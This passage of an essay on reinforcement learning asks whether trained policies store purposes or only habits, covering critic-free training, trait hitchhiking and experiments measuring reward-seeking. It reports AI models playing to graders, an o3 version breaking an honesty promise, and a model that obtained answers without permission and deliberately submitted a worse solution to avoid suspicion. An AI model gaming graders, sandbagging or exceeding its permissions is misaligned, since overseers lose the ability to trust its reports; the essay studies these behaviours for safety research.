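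Schulz and Scheuber propose a test of this kind, in which one copy of an agent would train briefly on tasks where its actions earn rewards and an identical copy would train for much longer. The experimenters would then make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent so or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so. They would test both copies without feedback so that neither could learn during the test.

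A language model could pass or fail by imitating what it has read about habits, so Schulz and Scheuber would also give an untrained copy a written account of the training and see whether it behaves the same way. The most informative step would be to silence the pathway that connects the cue to the response. If the agent then stopped working for the worthless outcome, it still had the knowledge and the habit had been overriding it. If it continued, the knowledge itself was probably weak. This step is possible only if researchers can tell the habit and the knowledge apart inside the network.

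## If the policy does not record the purpose, where does the purpose reside?

People who study chatbots disagree about what purpose it serves when a model checks a sum it would have got right anyway. Some hold that nothing in the model corresponds to a purpose, because training has simply produced a model that checks. Philosophers of biology explain the purpose of hearts and wings by their history, and on that view the purpose of the check lies in the history of training. Others expect to find the purpose inside the policy, as a goal that checking serves, and suspect that this goal may be to get a high score. Alternatively, the model may work out the purpose each time from the task in its prompt.

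*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that rival predictions about what will drive powerful AI systems are justified in the same way: each proposed motivation would lead to behavior that reinforcement learning favors. Good behavior during training therefore fits them all. The predictions differ on what happens when circumstances change, and on what a policy loses if it never had a critic.

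### Reward as a shaper of tendencies

A policy update uses reward only to set how much to strengthen whatever the policy did. The policy doesn't have to receive reward as an input or have it as a goal. In the key-and-door example, reward coincides with an open door, the click of the lock and the end of the episode. Training strengthens whatever computation led the agent to use the key, and that computation may well concern doors and not reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) credits Turner (2022) with the point that a model can reliably earn reward without reasoning about the reward process or having any concept of reward.

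Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy don't resolve this question, because they assume that the agent tries every action often enough. A model that has never tried to edit its own test results gets no reinforcement for doing so.

This account is weakest when the score differs slightly but consistently from how well the task was done. Suppose honest work scores 0.90 on average and playing to the grader scores 0.92. With the natural gradient and a step size of 1, each update adds 0.02 to the log-odds of playing to the grader. A policy that starts out playing to the grader in one answer out of a thousand will do so in 96% of answers after 500 updates. For training to leave only an interest in the task, the score must therefore match the task almost perfectly, which is hard to achieve when people or other models give the scores.

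A defender can reply that an agent that understands its training might avoid the first attempt, much as people refuse an addictive drug because they foresee what they would come to want. This reply is weaker for language models because they are trained on text about tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about the grader that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

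If the policy has only tendencies, discarding the critic doesn't remove any purpose from it. Two matched policies, one trained with a critic and one without, should be equally likely to keep taking a step that no longer serves a purpose, unless the critic's errors or the noise from assigning credit to whole answers gave them different habits during training.

### Purpose as a fact about the past

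The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. In Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory of "proper functions", function also depends on history. A thing has the function that its ancestors performed when they survived and multiplied, even if it never performs that function itself. For example, the function of a sperm cell is to fertilize an egg, though most sperm cells never reach one.

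Training fits this pattern quite well. The finished model often checks its work because earlier checks led to right answers, so the function of a check is to catch errors, even on an easy sum that has none. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin tends to move right because moving right led to the coin during training. By this standard, the function of moving right is still to reach the coin, and running past it in the altered levels is a malfunction.

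The historical account settles whether the key is a means or an end, but it helps little in predicting what the agent will do. The policy that takes the key with probability 0.87 makes the same choices whether training rewarded the door or the key itself. On the historical account, the key is a means in the first case and an end in the second, even though the two policies could be the same list of numbers. Defenders of the account accept this, and Millikan accepts the parallel conclusion that a perfect copy of a living thing that came together by chance would have no proper functions.

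History can also be ambiguous. If a coin always stands against the right-hand wall, moving right leads to both, and someone has to decide which of them explains the updates. In training, engineers can usually find the answer by reading the reward program, which in this case gave 10 points for the coin and none for the wall. The answer is harder to find when the grader is itself a network.

A critic makes the history harder to interpret. When the critic overrated the key at λ = 0, the policy's preference for the key grew more than the door's reward could justify. A mistaken forecast caused the extra preference, and no past success explains it. Without a critic, every update depends on the score of a finished answer, so the explanation of a preference always ends in something that was scored. The historical account therefore predicts that purposes are at least as definite after critic-free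 training as after training with a critic, and that they lie outside the policy either way.

### Which traits spread

The historical account needs a way to distinguish what training selected from what merely came along with it. Biologists can use the Price equation for this. It usually describes how the average value of a trait in a population changes through selection and other factors (Mann, *The Price Equation Since Price*). *Behavioral selection in structured populations* (Borgstede, 2024) builds on a framework that uses an extended form of the equation to join reinforcement learning with natural selection.

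For a policy, the population is the range of answers it might give to a prompt. Let z(a) be 1 if answer a shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w(a) whose average is 1. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

E[w·z] − E[z] = Cov(w, z)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Under the natural gradient with a small step η, w is approximately 1 + η·A, so the trait's share changes by about η·Cov(A, z). A trait spreads to the extent that the answers showing it get more credit than the rest, whether or not the trait had anything to do with the credit.

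Suppose half of a model's answers include an arithmetic check, and those get a credit of +1 while the others get −1. The covariance between checking and credit is 0.5. Suppose the model also numbers its lines in 80% of the answers with a check and 20% of those without. Numbering has no effect on the score, but its covariance with credit is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so it spreads at three-fifths of the rate of the check. Numbering gains steadily for as long as it accompanies the check, whereas the stock phrase in the earlier example drifted at random and gained nothing on average.

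*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this arithmetic with GRPO, which uses no critic. In a simulation with a finite table of actions, reward depended only on a hidden quality, and the experimenters varied the correlation between that quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the path reconstructed from the equation overlapped the observed one. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however useful it might have been. The paper then extends the test to small language models in post-training.

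Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. People have so far mostly discussed these pressures qualitatively. Teun van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework empirically across different training pipelines and models.

Variety in the training may be one of these pressures. *Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy mathematical model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A rough calculation shows why it might. Suppose training can add a total of 10 to the log-odds of a successful approach over one that fails, split evenly across environments. A shortcut that works in one environment gains only that environment's share, while a general approach gains all 10. Suppose also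 that the general approach starts out a thousand times less likely than the shortcut. With one environment, both gain 10, so the ratio doesn't change. With ten environments, the shortcut gains 1 and the general approach gains 10, which makes the general approach about eight times more likely than the shortcut. The calculation ignores that credit in an environment shrinks toward zero once some approach has solved it.

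In the post's model, reward-seeking reasoning that is very unlikely at the start can still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. On logarithmic scales of initial likelihood and training diversity, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line. A comment on the post points out that this rough calculation assumes the general approach transfers between environments better than the local skills can be learned.

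Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies the idea of selection to whole motivations. It distinguishes AIs that pursue something close to selection itself, such as a high score, from schemers, which behave well in training only to protect a long-term goal. A patchwork of narrower drives could earn about the same reward as either, so which one emerges depends on other factors, such as simplicity. A single goal that applies in every situation is reinforced in all of them. Scheming also requires reasoning about when to stop cooperating, which might fade because training never uses it.

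One goal that Redwood Research considers is a high return on the current action alone. If the only reward comes at the end, every action has the same return, so an agent with this goal behaves just like one that wants a high score for the whole answer. This keeps the two goals aligned under GRPO, except that clipping can make the incentives of different actions conflict slightly, as Redwood Research notes. A critic with λ below 1 separates the goals further. Early tokens then get most of their credit from the critic, so training should favor text that the critic scores highly, even if the answer later fails. On this reasoning, a policy trained without a critic has one fewer wrong goal it could learn.

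### The grader as a goal inside the policy

If a policy aims for a high score, the score is the purpose of all its useful habits. Finding out whether a model is like this requires testing it where its grader rewards something other than what its users or developers want, because in ordinary training the two coincide.

Højmark and colleagues did so by changing what models believe. They wrote descriptions of imaginary worlds in which, for example, the automatic grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and the researchers trained the model under study on them. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never how AI models behave, because the model might then just imitate the behaviour it had read about. Stating the preference in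 a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or treat it as a test.

Their first design gave each model a preference for only one party, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. The final design therefore sets two parties against each other and uses two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers a feature and the other party its opposite, and the second copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the feature, the measure is

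Δ = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite)

where logit is the log-odds. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. On short programming tasks, the method correctly picked out the favored party in three models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the leadership.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

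| Stage of the run | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences relative to those of users, leadership or the law also tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted toward the grader by 33 percentage points on average before it was trained to cheat on tests, and by 86 points afterwards.

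The promise experiment comes close to the devaluation test that earlier studies of tool use lacked. It changes the reward the model expects for its behaviour, gives it no practice at the task, and then tests whether the behaviour stops. A fixed habit of finishing the job would continue even after the model was told that the grader values honesty. In the late version of o3, the behaviour mostly stopped, so its dishonesty depended on a belief about reward.

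The result has limits. On the earlier version, both sets of documents pushed broken promises well below the original rate, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. It also compares more reinforcement learning with less, not training with and without a critic. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it.

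Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which linear probes showed that the model represented environments differently according to how easy they were to cheat in. The difference grew during training, and steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Steering provides better evidence of a working goal than a probe alone, because it tests whether the representation affects what the model does.

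A model could represent a goal without a critic. It learns the concept of a grader from text, and training only has to strengthen its use of that concept. So this account predicts that models without a critic can pass a devaluation test if they can understand the change as a change in what earns approval. The goal still wouldn't include a record of how much each habit helped, because a model that checks its arithmetic and writes list comprehensions to please a grader has the same overall aim in both cases.

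### Working the purpose out again

A model may not need to store the purpose of a step if it can derive the step from the task. Asked to reach a goal behind a locked door, it can reason that it needs the key. When the key is useless, the model has no such reason to take it, and the language-model agent in the grid usually left it alone. On this account, the model works out the key's worth only while doing the task, in its written reasoning or its activations. A critic would contribute nothing at that point, so training without one should matter only if it left the model worse at reasoning.

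Researchers can then read the purpose in the model's own words if those words are accurate, as they sometimes appear to be. Late versions of o3 often gave the grader's preference as their reason for breaking the promise. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues summarize, describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

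But written reasoning leaves out a lot. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so they took some of those actions without stating a motive. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) showing that even when a model reasons about its grader, the reasoning often doesn't clearly correspond to the action it takes.

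Timing raises a further doubt. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found that reasoning models often keep writing long after their trial answer has settled. The later text can't have produced that answer, although it could have changed it. Sun and colleagues could also tell from a model's activations, before it had written anything, whether it needed a tool, yet the model then called the tool regardless.

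Derivation can also give the wrong purpose without any intent to deceive. A model that acquired a habit of checking through training can still write that it is checking "to be safe", because that is what people write when they check. To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues measure how the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs change, instead of relying on its explanations.

### What goes wrong when a means becomes an end

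*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, shows that in one small environment, a system that loses track of which steps are means gets nearly the worst possible outcome, even if it keeps taking those steps.

The environment has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and choosing to move succeeds only with small probability ε. Success leads to the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal state, which has a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

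When M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one in each of the others. It collects 19 points every 17 steps, an average of 1.12 per step. An agent that stops in the instrumental state averages −1, the lowest possible.

Now give the agent a slightly wrong reward, a blend of the true reward r and the value V of each state:

r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V

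The fraction β measures how much the designers have confused being valuable with being rewarding. Values here are relative, so we can set the common state's value to 0. The instrumental state is then worth 16.8, because it is one step from the big reward, and the terminal state is worth 18.9.

| | True reward | β = 0.10 | β = 0.13 | β = 1 (value only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
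| Reward in the instrumental state | −1 | 0.78 | 1.31 | 16.8 |
| Reward in the terminal state | 20 | 19.89 | 19.85 | 18.9 |
| Average if the agent always moves | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 2.10 |
| Average if it stays in the instrumental state | −1 | 0.78 | 1.31 | 16.8 |

At β = 0.10, moving on is still best. At β = 0.13, the agent earns more of the wrong reward by staying next to the goal forever, and the person gets −1 per step. The terminal state still has by far the largest reward in that column, but the agent can visit it only once in 17 steps, while it can collect 1.31 per step by staying put. Less confusion is enough to cause this when the goal is harder to revisit. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the threshold falls to about 1.1%, and the person's average drops from 9.8 to −1.

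Marklund and colleagues also show how designers could arrive at such a reward by accident. A common method learns a reward from people's choices between short recordings of behaviour, assuming that people add up the rewards they see. But people also consider where a recording ends, and prefer one that finishes beside the goal. If each recording is a single step and people judge the final state by its true value, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, as in the last column of the table.

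They cite a 2018 case in which agents learned to play Atari games from learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder to get a key. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high wherever people expected good things to follow. Their own hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which could keep achieving small successes with a patient but never complete the cure, since a cured patient needs no more sessions.

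### Would it happen to a policy that has lost the distinction?

The theorem concerns an agent that maximizes a wrong reward. By contrast, a policy trained on the right reward, with its critic discarded, has no reward to maximize. It holds something like a sum of past advantages rather than a list of state values.

In the three-state example with M = 20, the optimal advantage of moving is 0 in both states where the agent has a choice. The advantage of staying is −1.12 in the common state and −2.12 in the instrumental one. An agent trained with these advantages as its reward would always move, because staying gives a negative reward and moving gives 0. Marklund and colleagues cite a proof by Knox and colleagues (2024) that, in general, optimal policies remain optimal when the optimal advantage serves as the reward. The policy's probabilities leave out the value of the instrumental state, which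 caused the problem in the table.

The protection depends on how accurate the advantages are. Knox and colleagues also found that agents trained on a learned approximation of the optimal advantage did poorly in a set of episodic environments. A trained policy's preferences are approximations too, and they include the critic's old errors and whatever happened to accompany the rewarded steps. Training a second system to treat those preferences as rewards is riskier than running the policy as it stands.

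The danger returns if the policy contains something it pursues by planning. Suppose a model represents how close it is to success, as the value axis may do, and training strengthens its tendency to choose whatever raises that estimate. The model would then be maximizing an estimate of value, and the last column of the table would apply to it with or without a critic. Li and colleagues found that removing such a direction changed their agent's response to good and bad news by only a fifth, so for now this mechanism is mostly hypothetical.

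A policy can also come to pursue something other than the goal for a simpler reason. The agent in Keys and Chests kept pursuing keys it couldn't use because collecting keys and opening chests had always gone together in its training mazes, even though it was rewarded only for opening chests.
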